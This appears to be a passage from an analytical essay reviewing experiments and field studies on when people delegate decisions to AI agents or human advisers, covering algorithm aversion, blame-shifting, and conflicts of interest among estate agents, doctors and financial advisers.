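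Zhu and colleagues consider algorithm aversion the simplest explanation for the preference, because players wanted to be able to override a system that was better than they were. This argument seems weak because the instructions deliberately left out how well the model performed, so wanting to check its offers was a sensible precaution. One player who chose the adviser liked that "I still have full control," which could reflect either a desire for control itself or a fear of bad trades.

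The evidence that delegation increased earnings is also uncertain. None of the three kinds of help changed group gains by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple tests, and the groups without AI came from an earlier experiment. The increase with the delegate looks too large for the model's skill alone to explain. Groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the possible gains, so an increase of 8.4 percentage points implies about 62%, whereas simulated groups made up only of AI agents achieved 59.5%.

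Zhu and colleagues argue that the delegate did best because people spoil the AI's offers when they can interfere. Players changed 29% of the adviser's offers before sending them, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Players with the coach revised their drafts after only 31% of its comments, which could explain its poor result. But other players accepted about as many of the adviser's offers as of the delegate's, and the accepted offers were worth nearly as much. The larger difference was in the offers players made without help, which were worth more in games with the delegate. Players with the adviser were also short of time, because the model took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond.

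Delegation may also have benefited players who didn't delegate. In games with the delegate, people who never used it for an offer earned 21.6% more than people in groups without AI, and slightly more than those who did use it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's better offers improved the trades available to everyone. The 21.6% difference wasn't statistically significant after correction either, and the players who never used the delegate may have been better bargainers. The adviser proposed similar offers, but players who ignored it saw no such benefit.

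### Beliefs about accuracy

People who think an agent is inaccurate have a reason not to delegate to it, whether or not they like software. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy before each decision to delegate or not. The 240 American participants worked through 30 problems that involved checking grammar, planning trips or answering questions about images. They could answer each problem themselves or let the AI do it, and then saw the correct answer. The AI's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time in grammar, 60% in travel and 90% with images.

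Participants delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. In the model that includes both beliefs, the odds of delegating were about 21% higher for each 10-percentage-point increase in a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy, and about 14% lower for each 10-point increase in self-confidence. These associations are fairly similar in size, although Biswas and colleagues describe beliefs about the AI as the main influence. The similarity is close to what the expected-harm explanation predicts, since someone who simply compared the AI's chances of being right with their own would respond equally strongly to both. The results are correlational, because the experimenters didn't assign participants their beliefs.

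Participants were slow to change their beliefs, typically moving about half as far as they should have. Suppose a participant thinks the AI is right 60% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen four answers. If the next answer is wrong, the estimate should fall by a fifth, to 48%, but a typical participant would lower it only to about 54%. People who start out too optimistic or too pessimistic will therefore delegate too much or too little for a while.

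Participants also carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. Those who ended a task with a 10-point higher estimate of its accuracy began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher, even though the AI's accuracy in grammar did not predict its accuracy with images. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational. That is probably too strict outside their experiment, since an AI model that is good at one task is often good at others.

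People can also delegate badly because they misjudge their own abilities. *Collaboration and delegation between humans and artificial intelligence*, from the University of Cologne, describes research in which participants classified images and could pass some to an AI. They could have outperformed every other arrangement by passing on the right images. They tried to delegate well but didn't recognise which images were hard for them, so they kept some they should have handed over. An observer who counted only those images could easily mistake this for algorithm aversion.

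*When cooperation is handed to an algorithm*, from the German research centre RC Trust, describes participants who played cooperation games either themselves or through an AI. They were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more than playing themselves, and less likely if it had earned them less.

#### Weaker and imaginary agents

Slow-changing beliefs matter more when the software improves quickly, and most of these experiments tested agents much weaker than those available in late 2026. Dietvorst and colleagues used a statistical model that could only forecast. Candrian and Scherer published before ChatGPT appeared. Normann and colleagues' algorithm followed one fixed rule. Zhu and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash over a more capable model because the more capable one took more than 40 seconds to respond. In Schaap and Bosse's experiments, participants judged an algorithm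 from a short description. Biswas and colleagues decided in advance which of their AI's answers would be wrong.

Turning down a weak tool can be good judgment, so the share of people who refused one of these tools is a poor guide to how many would refuse a current AI agent. Experiments that use scripts or descriptions are less affected by this problem. A promised profit of 21% means the same whatever technology produces it, so a comparison between a human and an algorithm with the same promised profit should stay informative longer than a delegation rate.

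Experience with older tools may still affect how people use new ones. A saver who saw an early chatbot invent facts may remain too wary of a much better AI agent. Another saver, whose agent writes excellent emails, may trust it too readily with the $10,000.

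## Experiments that vary who bears the consequences

If people resist delegating a decision because they will have to live with the result, they should delegate it more readily when the result affects only someone else. Researchers can test this by offering people the same choice and changing only who gets the outcome.

A difference between the two cases would still have two possible explanations. Suppose 20% of people let a colleague choose a hotel for them, but 50% let the colleague choose when the hotel is for their boss. The normal rate may be 50%, with people holding on to decisions about themselves, or it may be 20%, with people unusually eager to hand off decisions about others. To tell these apart, researchers have to change something else, such as whether the boss will know who chose.

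### Booking a hotel for the boss

Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham published several such experiments in 2016. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people 'pass the buck'* describes one in which participants imagined that they or their boss needed a hotel for a business trip. They could pick the hotel themselves or leave the choice to an office manager. Participants were more likely to delegate when the room was for the boss, especially if the options were two-star hotels rather than five-star ones. Across the experiments, people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice for someone else as one for themselves.

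Another experiment used only unappealing hotels and varied whether the boss would know who had booked the hotel. Participants delegated more when the boss would know. This favours the second explanation, that people are eager to get rid of decisions about others, because the boss stays in an unappealing hotel either way and only the participant's chance of being blamed changes.

Even when the boss wouldn't know, participants delegated more when choosing for the boss than for themselves. The explanation in Steffel (2016), *With great power, comes great responsibility*, is that people also dread feeling responsible for someone else's bad outcome. But some participants may have delegated to get the boss a better room, since people know their own taste in hotels better than their boss's, and an office manager may know the boss's taste better than they do.

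A wish for expertise can't fully explain why people delegate. In an experiment with a coworker who either had or lacked relevant expertise, participants generally preferred the expert. But when all the options were unappealing, they would delegate to anyone who could take on the responsibility and blame, even someone without expertise. The researchers found no similar increase in how often participants postponed the choice or flipped a coin, which would let them avoid choosing without shifting the blame to someone else.

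Participants also delegated less if they would still be officially responsible for the outcome. They avoided delegating to people of lower status even when those people would be officially responsible, because the participants expected to be blamed anyway.

### Difficult choices of one's own

People also delegate choices whose consequences they will bear themselves. Steffel and Williams made such choices harder in various ways and counted how many people delegated them.

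| Choice for oneself | What made it harder | Delegated when easy | Delegated when hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earphones to keep | The two pairs were similar | 11% | 28% |
| A jelly bean to taste | 25 flavours instead of five | 17% | 28% |
| Whether to have neck surgery | Medical jargon | 20% | 38% |
| A new doctor | Each doctor had a different advantage | 29% | 44% |
| A foreign film to rent | Participants liked the two films about equally | 44% | 66% |

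The earphones and jelly beans were real, and participants imagined the other choices. The jelly bean result narrowly missed statistical significance. In four of the five experiments, most people made the decision themselves even when it was hard, but many others delegated although they would bear the outcome. When the choice of film was hard, 54% left it to a friend who had seen neither film.

Steffel and Williams think people delegate hard choices to avoid regret. They tested this with pairs of ice cream flavours. Participants delegated more when they had ranked the two flavours similarly, so that either choice might prove to be a mistake. They didn't delegate significantly more when they disliked both flavours, although this made disappointment more likely.

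The gap between choosing for oneself and for the boss was wider for two-star hotels, more likely because people were trying to get rid of the boss's unpleasant choice than because they were holding on more firmly to their own. With ice cream, people were no more reluctant to give up a choice between disliked flavours than one between good flavours, although a scoop of ice cream matters much less than a hotel.

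Delegating reduces a person's sense of responsibility without removing it. In a pilot study, participants imagined disliking their ice cream. They rated their own responsibility at 5.9 out of 7 if they had chosen the flavour and 4.5 if the server had. They rated the server's responsibility at only 3.3 when the server had chosen.

Regret also explains less than Steffel and Williams' account suggests. In their statistical model, hard choices led people to delegate mostly because the choices felt difficult, so many people may just want someone else to handle the difficulty. The lowest plausible estimate of the effect through difficulty was more than four times the highest for either path involving regret.

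Steffel and Williams also conclude that the importance of a decision makes no difference to whether people delegate it. In the experiment with doctors, some participants imagined being tied to their choice for a year, with fees for switching early, while others imagined being free to switch. When the choice was hard, 41% of the first group and 48% of the second delegated, but the difference was not significant. However, participants rated the binding choice only slightly more important than the other (4.9 against 4.6 out of 7), and both choices were imaginary, so the experiment is a weak test of how people behave when their savings are at risk.

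### Can software take the blame?

An AI agent has no rank, and nobody can discipline it. If an employee lets one book a bad hotel for their boss, the boss will probably blame the employee. People who delegate decisions that affect others mainly to pass on the blame should therefore find software less useful than an office manager, regardless of who is legally liable. The same people might still delegate their own difficult choices to software, since nobody else would blame them for the result.

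Research by Elena Freisinger and Sabrina Schneider fits this prediction. According to the abstract in TU Ilmenau's *News am Fachgebiet Innovationsmanagement*, people were less willing to delegate an ethically difficult decision to AI when deciding for someone else than when deciding for themselves. Steffel and her colleagues had found the opposite for human delegates. FHV's *Are we delegating responsibility to AI?* (2026) explains that people who decide for others feel responsible towards them.

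However, Freisinger and Schneider varied whom people were deciding for, which isn't quite the same as varying who suffered. The cases included mass layoffs and plant closures, which harm employees whoever the manager is acting for. They also found that people affected by such decisions did not generally prefer a human decision-maker.

Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, looked for blame-shifting more directly. They asked 288 people in Germany to imagine predicting how well software engineers would perform as consultants. Some learned that the lowest-scoring engineers would lose their jobs, and others that the highest-scoring would be promoted. Participants could make the predictions themselves or use those of an algorithm about as accurate as they were. 25% delegated when the predictions would decide dismissals and 21% when they would decide promotions. The difference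 was not significant, although people who use software to escape blame should use it more for dismissals.

Seeing the algorithm make mistakes had a larger effect. 15% of participants who had watched it make ten practice predictions delegated to it, compared with 30% of those who hadn't. But no real engineer's job was at risk, so participants had little blame to avoid.

Whether software protects its user from blame depends on how other people judge the user. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people held a human more responsible for a bad moral outcome when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another person. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers placed slightly more of the responsibility on a human adviser than on an AI one, but they did not punish people less for having followed a human's advice.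 Hüholt and Szech cite a contrary result from 2021, in which observers punished people less for a bad outcome when those people had delegated to a machine rather than a person.

Software may be better at relieving guilt. Hüholt and Szech also cite research from 2024 in which people placed more responsibility on AI for their own wrongdoing than for someone else's. In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and another person. About 35% chose to have ChatGPT carry out the transfer, even though this made the experiment much longer. These participants gave away significantly less money, and people who saw the AI as more responsible were more likely to use it.

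Participants with a stronger concern for others were more likely to involve the AI. This makes it less likely that transfers were smaller because selfish people were drawn to the AI for some other reason. Tontrup and Sprigman think people who care more about others have more guilt to avoid when they keep the money.

### A real donation

Hüholt and Szech gave participants a decision that affected other people but not their own pay. They could leave a $5 donation with a charity that would provide a mosquito net for one child, or switch to a $7 donation that would provide vitamin A supplements for seven children. They could also delegate the choice to another participant or to an AI, depending on their group. The researchers paid out one donation in ten, and people who delegated never learned which charity had received the money.

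People don't become eager to delegate just because the outcome falls on someone else. In the first study, with 800 participants, mostly students, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and about 7% when it was a person. The rest kept the decision, although none of them would bear its consequences. Some may have felt a duty to decide, and others may have enjoyed choosing a charity.

The second study drew on broader samples in Germany and the United States. It also included a version in which the donation was imaginary.

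| Available delegate | Delegated an imaginary donation | Delegated a real donation |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 25.9% | 29.7% |
| Another participant | 20.7% | 15.9% |

When the consequences were real, people were more willing to delegate to the AI and less willing to delegate to a stranger. Hüholt and Szech had expected people to delegate more to the AI, because a real donation gives them more responsibility that they can avoid by delegating, but hadn't expected them to delegate less to humans. This second result shows that people can become more reluctant to delegate even when all the added consequences are for someone else.

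Saving effort doesn't explain the increase for AI very well. People with an imaginary donation never had to pick a charity, even if they refused to delegate, so delegating saved them no effort. People with a real donation could avoid picking a charity by delegating, but delegating to a human would have saved them just as much effort.

Participants who delegated reported feeling about 0.8 points less responsible on a five-point scale, and the difference was larger when the delegate was an AI. Delegating may not have caused this difference, since people who want less responsibility may be more likely to delegate.

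In the first study, 44% of participants who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4% said the person would make a better decision, and 44% said they wanted to hand over responsibility.

Hüholt and Szech suspect that confidence in the AI is partly an excuse. When participants could delegate to an AI, they rated AI's ability to make such decisions at an average of 2.81 out of 5 if the donation was real and 2.63 if it was imaginary. When they could delegate only to a person, the average was 2.47 in both cases. The researchers assigned participants to these groups at random, so the chance to hand a real decision to an AI seems to have raised people's opinion of its ability. The effect was small, and even the highest average was below the middle of the scale.

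Participants knew nothing about how the AI worked, which made it easier for them to believe whatever suited them. It was a neural network trained to imitate people who had made the choice themselves. The only human alternative was another participant with no particular authority, the sort of delegate people avoided in the 2016 experiments. People might have delegated more often to an expert on charities, or to someone who could publicly take responsibility, than they did to the AI.

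#### Delegation and cheating

Delegating to software can also make it easier to be dishonest when the person delegating stands to gain. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid participants more for reporting higher rolls of a die that nobody else could see. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. The proportion fell to 75% when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting the rolls, 50% when they chose examples for it to learn from, and 15% when they set a dial between accuracy and profit.

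Köbis and colleagues found that when delegation was optional, about half of the participants delegated, whichever method of instructing the machine was available. They had expected more people to delegate when they could cheat without explicitly telling the machine to. Vague instructions did change what people asked the machine to do.

### When more depends on the choice

People may become more reluctant to delegate as the consequences grow, but it matters who faces them. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (2023), Filiz, Judek and colleagues asked 143 students to imagine running a business that could use either an algorithm or human experts. The algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. Participants earned an extra €4 if the option they chose succeeded, so choosing the experts cost them €0.40 on average.

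When the business drove passengers, read medical scans or assessed criminal case files, 51% of participants chose the algorithm over the experts, compared with 71% when it arranged dates, selected recipes or forecast the weather. The serious consequences fell on imaginary passengers, patients and defendants. Participants' pay was set the same way in every case, by a draw from a pack of cards with seven winning cards for the algorithm and six for the experts, so fear of losing money can't explain the difference.

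Everyone in this experiment also had to delegate, so the result concerns only the choice between software and experts. The six services differ in more than how serious their consequences are. Participants rated the recipes at 7.9 out of 10 for seriousness, not far below the criminal files at 8.7. Filiz and colleagues report that earlier studies had conflicting results on whether more serious consequences make people more averse to algorithms.

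Pochampally (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, suggests that people may care more about whether they can undo an action than about how much is at stake. Twenty students used the AI agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. They trusted it least, and had the strongest desire to approve its actions, when it handled a moderately important email, which is hard to take back and is seen by other people. They were less concerned about a more important task whose result they could check.

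The students also regretted letting the agent act without a preview even when they rated the result as successful, so that regret can't have come from a bad outcome. But with only 20 students and five very different tasks, it isn't possible to tell which feature of the email worried them.

#### When the chooser's own money is at stake

In Bartling and colleagues' experiment, the premium people placed on control roughly doubled when the payoffs doubled. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, also varied the chooser's own stakes, but their participants took advice rather than delegating the decision. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, and some could ask an AI for help with each one. In one of the studies, those with money at stake gained $0.10 for a right answer and lost $0.10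 for a wrong one. They asked the AI for help with an average of 4.5 questions, while those with nothing at stake asked for help with 5.3.

Having money at stake seems to have made people resist the AI, but this was also good judgment because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that the AI usually got wrong. Among people who could consult it, the share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16% when money was at stake, while people without access to it answered about 28% correctly. If the AI had been reliable, someone who feared losing money would have had good reason to ask it more often. Repeating the experiment with a reliable AI could therefore show whether higher stakes make people reluctant to rely on AI or just more careful about its quality.

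#### Medical care for oneself and for others

The clearest case in which bearing the consequences seems to increase resistance is in medicine. Longoni and Bonezzi (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, report that people's resistance to care from an AI disappeared when the care was for someone else. They attribute the resistance to a worry that the AI would overlook what is unusual about a patient, and people who thought of themselves as more unusual resisted more. The resistance also disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, or when the AI only supported a human doctor's decision.

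This is a form of expected harm, because the patients feared that software would treat them worse than a doctor would. They didn't have the same fear for other people. They also weren't trying to keep the decision, since the alternative was another provider. A saver with complicated taxes might likewise refuse to let an AI agent manage their own account but recommend it to a brother, because they assume his finances are simpler. *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2020) adds that people weigh this resistance against considerations such as cost and performance.

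### Resistance or eagerness?

When the delegate is a person who can take the blame, eagerness to get rid of decisions about others is the better supported of the two explanations. People delegated more when the boss would find out who had booked the hotel, and they were willing to delegate to someone who knew nothing about the choice. A wish to control one's own outcomes doesn't explain either result.

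But even when someone else bears the consequences, people's willingness to delegate depends on whom they can delegate to. Most people kept the donation decision when they could hand it only to a stranger or an AI, and Freisinger and Schneider's participants were less willing to use AI when acting for others.

There is less evidence that bearing the consequences itself causes resistance. The experiments on the control premium show that many people will pay to keep decisions about their own money, but not that they would pay less if the money belonged to someone else. The medical experiments do compare cases where people bear the consequences themselves with cases where someone else does, but fear of worse treatment accounts for the difference.

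A better test would repeat Freundt and colleagues' experiment, in which people could pay to choose between two equally attractive gambles, but give the winnings to a stranger. If participants would pay to choose for themselves but nothing to choose for the stranger, bearing the outcome would explain their resistance. If they would pay to avoid choosing for the stranger, they would be eager to avoid the responsibility. Offering both a human and a software delegate would show whether that eagerness depends on having someone to blame.

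## Field evidence on human advisers

Outside the laboratory, a client may be right to be wary of an adviser. Researchers can test this by comparing what experts do for themselves with what they do for clients. If estate agents hold out for a better price only when selling their own houses, their clients are losing money through misplaced trust rather than bad luck.

In most of these field studies, the client keeps the formal right to decide. A homeowner accepts the offer, a patient consents to surgery and a saver approves each trade. But clients who can't judge a recommendation usually follow it, so the adviser has what Aghion and Tirole called real authority.

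### Estate agents and their own homes

Suppose a house would sell for $300,000 today, or for $310,000 if the owner waited longer. At a traditional American commission of 6%, the extra $10,000 raises the commission by $600. Half of that typically goes to the buyer's agent, and the seller's agent splits the other $300 with their firm. The seller's agent gains $150 from the higher price, and the owner gains $9,400. If waiting means the agent must spend another $200 on advertising, the agent loses money by recommending it. An agent who owned the house would keep about $9,550 of the extra $10,000 and would pay for the advertising.

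In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2008) tested whether agents respond to this difference. They studied nearly 100,000 home sales in the Chicago suburbs, including about 3,300 in which agents sold their own homes. These homes sold for 3.7% more than comparable homes and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. The differences were larger where agents knew more than their clients. Han and Hong (2014) cite a 2005 study by Rutherford, Springer and Yavas with similar results.

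On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100. Receiving the money 9.5 days later costs about $470 at 6% interest, so most owners would presumably have waited too if they had known what the agent knew.

The main weakness of the comparison is that agents may own better houses. Levitt and Syverson adjusted for the features they could observe, but agents may know which repairs impress buyers, and the listing may not reflect that. Agents may also be in less of a hurry to move, and patient sellers tend to take longer to sell and get higher prices, whoever advises them.

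The 3.7% figure doesn't measure what the house would fetch without an agent, so even if poor advice caused the full 3.7%, it wouldn't follow that owners should sell without one.

### Doctors as patients

Obstetricians usually earn more for a caesarean section than for a vaginal birth. Medicare, the American public insurer, paid doctors an average of $2,295 for a caesarean and $1,926 for a vaginal birth, and a caesarean takes less time. A woman in labor can hardly get a second opinion, but if she is a doctor, she may be able to tell whether she needs surgery.

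Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, matched California birth records from 1996 to 2005 with the state's register of doctors. They compared 3,286 first-time mothers who were doctors with about 579,000 who weren't, all from families where at least one parent had a degree. Some of the women gave birth in hospitals owned by a health insurer. Unlike other hospitals, these have a financial incentive to avoid caesareans, because they bear the cost of surgery and pay most of their doctors a salary. The table shows the share of births by caesarean section.

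| Hospital | Mothers who were doctors | Other mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Not owned by the insurer | 27.4% | 29.1% |
| Owned by the insurer | 31.0% | 26.1% |

After adjusting for age, health and other differences, Johnson and Rehavi found that mothers who were doctors were 2.1 percentage points less likely than other mothers to have a caesarean in ordinary hospitals. That amounts to one extra caesarean for every 47 births among the other mothers. In the insurer's hospitals, the rate for other mothers was almost five points lower than in ordinary hospitals, while the rate for doctors was about the same in both. Financial incentives seem to have changed treatment only for patients who couldn't judge it.

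Doctors were just as likely as other mothers to schedule a caesarean in advance. The whole gap in ordinary hospitals came from operations after labor had begun, so a preference for natural birth doesn't explain it. In Texas, where the records included some parents' medical specialties, doctors with the most relevant training were about four percentage points less likely than non-doctors to have a caesarean, compared with only about one point for doctors in other fields.

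Mothers who were doctors, and their babies, were also healthier. Outside the insurer's hospitals, the rates of serious tears and of infection were each more than one percentage point lower among doctors than among other mothers. The insurer's incentive had drawbacks for mothers who weren't doctors. They had more tears and heavy bleeding in its hospitals than elsewhere, though more of them avoided major surgery.

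In Johnson and Rehavi's model, an obstetrician who might be dealing with an informed patient gives better advice even without knowing whether she is informed. Let p be the chance that she can tell whether surgery is appropriate, and π the obstetrician's extra profit from operating. In the simplest version, the obstetrician recommends surgery too readily by an amount

(1 − p) × π / (2p).

If p rises from 10% to 50%, this distortion falls from 4.5π to 0.5π. A patient who seems likely to understand the decision is therefore much safer than one who obviously doesn't.

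Doctors may also know which obstetricians to choose, but this explains only part of the gap. Comparing women in the same California hospital reduced the gap from 2.1 points to 1.7. In Texas, comparing patients of the same obstetrician reduced it from 3.1 points to 2.5, though the 2.5 figure is imprecise. Johnson and Rehavi can't rule out that obstetricians take more care with colleagues. Only 520 of the doctors gave birth in the insurer's hospitals, so the results from those hospitals are also less certain.

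These doctors still relied on someone else to deliver their babies. Their advantage came from being able to question the recommendation, and a patient without that ability wouldn't gain it by refusing to delegate. The gap is also small enough to be consistent with Arrow's view that professional ethics restrain doctors, since most women who had caesareans would probably have had them even if they had been doctors.

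### Conflicted investment advice

ideas42's *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018), a summary from a behavioral research organisation, puts the cost of conflicted investment advice at $17 billion a year for Americans, with individual returns about one percentage point lower. Over 30 years, $10,000 grows to about $57,400 at 6% a year but to only $43,200 at 5%. Such estimates are hard to get right, because people who buy funds through brokers differ from those who don't. Some might have picked equally poor funds alone.

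An audit avoids this problem because the researchers decide what each client is like. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors to financial advisers, posing as customers with different portfolios. Some wanted to buy whatever had recently risen, a mistake that benefits an adviser who earns commissions on trades. Others already held diversified, low-fee index funds, which leave the adviser little to earn.

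The auditors made more than 250 visits in and around Boston. Advisers generally failed to correct customers' mistakes and often reinforced those that were profitable for the adviser. According to Schoar (2015), in *Middle Class Economics Forum*, a statement for a congressional event, advisers encouraged index funds in only 7.5% of sessions. In half of the sessions, advisers strongly pushed customers towards actively managed funds, which charge more to try to beat the market. They did this even when customers already had a good portfolio and would have been better off with no advice.

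But these were single meetings in one metropolitan area, and the auditors never invested any money. An adviser may go along with a new customer's mistakes at first and correct them later, when the customer is less likely to leave. The audit therefore measures the quality of first recommendations but not how much long-standing clients lose.

Schoar also reports that advisers with a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the client first, gave better advice than those registered only as brokers. The duty may have improved their conduct, or more conscientious people may choose jobs that carry it. Telling clients about the conflict seems to help less. Germany required advisers to explain how they were paid at the start of a session, and Schoar says the rule had no noticeable effect.

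### Advisers who take their own advice

The audit shows what advisers recommended but not why. An adviser who believes in expensive funds and one who only wants the commission would give customers much the same advice. How advisers invest their own savings should show which motive they have.

In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) found that advisers typically invested their own money just as they told their clients to. According to a 2018 version of the paper, the data came from two Canadian firms and covered 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients between 1999 and 2013.

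| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual fee of the funds they bought | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Share in index and similar passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Turnover in ordinary, taxable accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Annual return compared with the market, after fund fees | −3.1% | −3.7% |
| The same, after all other fees and commissions | −3.2% | −3.0% |

The comparison with the market adjusts for the kinds of risk each group took. Advisers bought slightly more expensive funds than their clients, traded more and favored recent winners a little more. Their returns were about the same as their clients' only because they collected commissions on their own purchases. Before fees, they would have earned about half a percentage point more a year by copying their clients' portfolios.

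Levitt and Syverson found that estate agents did better for themselves than for their clients, whereas these advisers made the same mistakes with their own money as with their clients'. Banning commissions would do little to improve the advice of someone who would recommend the same funds without them.

Advisers might, however, have held bad funds to advertise them to clients. The average adviser's account was worth 112,100 Canadian dollars, so a 3% shortfall cost about $3,400 a year. An adviser with 100 average clients looked after roughly $5.5 million. If holding the funds helped persuade those clients to buy expensive ones, and this brought in an extra 0.5% of that sum, the adviser would earn about $28,000 more, far more than the loss.

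However, advisers kept buying expensive funds and chasing returns after they left the industry, when they no longer had clients to persuade. Advisers with large portfolios of their own invested even more like their clients, although doing so just to persuade clients would have cost them the most. Clients also couldn't see an adviser's account unless the adviser showed it to them.

Linnainmaa and colleagues don't conclude that conflicts of interest are harmless. *Costly Financial Advice*, their 2015 draft, reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves. They also caution that advisers elsewhere may behave differently, and that a firm with bad incentives could hire people who sincerely believe in expensive funds. Such hiring is less likely at these two firms, because their advisers were independent and the firms screened them only for the required licences.

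The data also omit any accounts that advisers held outside their own firm. About a quarter of the firms' 4,407 advisers had no account at their firm, and others may have kept additional savings elsewhere. An adviser with a second account holding index funds at another firm would still look sincere in this study. Commissions may also shape advisers' beliefs, since people more easily believe in a product when their income depends on selling it. If so, an adviser can be both sincere and conflicted, and a ban on commissions might gradually change what new advisers believe.

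### The limits of an adviser's own stake

The Canadian advisers invested in the funds they sold, as Taleb and Sandis recommend, and their clients still trailed the market by about 3% a year. An adviser's own investment is evidence that the adviser believes in the fund, but the saver also needs to know whether that belief is correct. Giving agents a stake in the outcome addresses their bias but does little to correct what they get wrong through ignorance.

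Having a stake in the outcome can remove incompetent advisers over time only if their losses are noticeable. The return on the average adviser's portfolio typically differed from the Canadian market's by 7.4% a year because of the particular funds it held. With that much random variation, a shortfall of 3% a year takes about 24 years to distinguish from chance by the usual standard of two standard errors, so an adviser could lose money this way for a whole career and reasonably blame bad luck.

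Advisers seem to survive by attracting clients. Among those with more than 100 clients, 98.9% were still working a year later, compared with 81.2% of those with five or fewer. Returns may still matter, since clients might leave an adviser who does badly. But an adviser who sells well can evidently last a long time even with bad funds.

Linnainmaa and colleagues cite other experts who put their own money into a mistake, such as managers in securitised finance (the business of turning loans into tradable investments) who bought property for themselves during the mid-2000s housing boom. Pharmacists and chefs, in contrast, are less likely than other shoppers to pay extra for national brands. One plausible reason for the difference is how quickly people learn whether they were right. A chef can taste two brands of flour side by side, and an estate agent sees what dozens of similar houses sell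 for, whereas a fund adviser gets one noisy result a year.

A stake therefore protects the client most when the agent knows what is good for the client but is tempted to do something else. It would help with the seller's agent who gains $150 from a $10,000 increase in price. It helps much less with a sincere adviser whose theory of investing is wrong, and it can make matters worse, because a client who sees the adviser buying the same fund may put more money into it.

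The advisers did badly compared with a cheap index fund, but it is less clear whether they did worse than their clients would have done alone. Linnainmaa and colleagues note that people who invest without advisers also trade too often, chase returns and prefer expensive funds, so savers would still need another reason to invest alone.

### Are people wary of advisers?

Most people who buy or sell a home seem willing to rely on an agent. In the United States, 90% of them hire one, according to Gilbukh and Goldsmith-Pinkham (2020). In a study of 10.4 million listings, they found that homes listed by inexperienced agents were less likely to sell, yet these agents had a large share of the market. Owners of hard-to-sell homes may have ended up with less experienced agents, which would explain some of the difference. Still, we might expect a wary seller to at least check how many homes an agent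 has sold.

Investment clients can be passive too. When a Canadian adviser died, retired or left the industry, 85% of clients kept an account at the same firm. Of those, 87% got the same new adviser as the departing adviser's other clients, usually because the firm transferred the whole group. So nearly three-quarters of all the clients moved to an adviser they probably hadn't picked.

The clients then let the new adviser change how they invested. Fixed differences between clients explained 31% of the variation in how expensive their funds were, and adding the adviser's identity raised this to 48%. Clients' choices therefore depended heavily on who advised them, even though the advisers could not trade without approval. Financial knowledge didn't seem to protect clients the way medical training protected mothers, since those with moderate or high knowledge on the firms' forms paid higher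 fees than those with low knowledge.

#### Free advice that few people wanted

A German experiment seems to show the opposite attitude. For *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (2012), Utpal Bhattacharya, Andreas Hackethal and colleagues worked with a large brokerage that offered free investment advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen active customers. The adviser earned no commission on the recommendations. Only about 5% of the customers accepted, and those who most needed the advice were the least likely to take it. Those who accepted hardly followed the advice, and their portfolios improved little.

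If fear of a biased adviser were the main reason people avoid advice, removing the bias should have attracted many more customers. But customers may not have believed that a broker's free offer was unbiased, and some of those who didn't accept it probably ignored it rather than refused it.

Because the customers who received the offer were selected at random, they resembled the brokerage's other active customers, but not necessarily savers in general. People who trade through their own brokerage account have often already decided to manage without an adviser, so low interest is to be expected. And since the 400 who accepted chose themselves, their results can't show what the advice would have done for the other 95%.

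Distrust alone explains less well why some customers asked for advice and then ignored it. They may have wanted to keep control, or found that changing a portfolio took more effort than getting advice. Either way, offering good advice wasn't enough to get them to use it, and delegating would have required them to give up far more control.

#### Paying for someone to trust

In *Money Doctors* (2015), Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explain why people pay so much for investment managers who do worse than the market after fees. They compare these managers to doctors, whom patients value partly for reassurance. In their model, a saver finds the same risk less frightening when someone they trust manages it.

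A simple version shows how this works. A saver puts into stocks a share of the account equal to

(r − f) / (a × v),

where r is how much more stocks earn than the bank on average, f is the manager's fee on the money in stocks, v is the variance of stock returns and a is the saver's anxiety about risk. Suppose r is 5% and v is 0.04, which means that stocks typically move by 20% in a year.

An anxious saver investing alone has an a of 5 and puts $2,500 of the $10,000 into stocks, earning an average of $125 more than the bank would pay. With a trusted manager, a falls to 1 and the saver puts in $7,500. After the manager's 2% fee of $150, this earns an average of $225 more than the bank. The saver would accept any fee up to about 2.8% rather than invest alone, even though the manager has no skill at picking stocks.

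Trust also protects the manager from cheaper competitors. If the saver's a with a rival firm were 2, the rival would have to charge less than about 0.8% to win the account. In this model, free advice from a stranger is worth nothing to the saver if it leaves them as anxious as before. This may partly explain why so few of the German customers accepted advice that was free of conflicts of interest but didn't come from anyone they already trusted.

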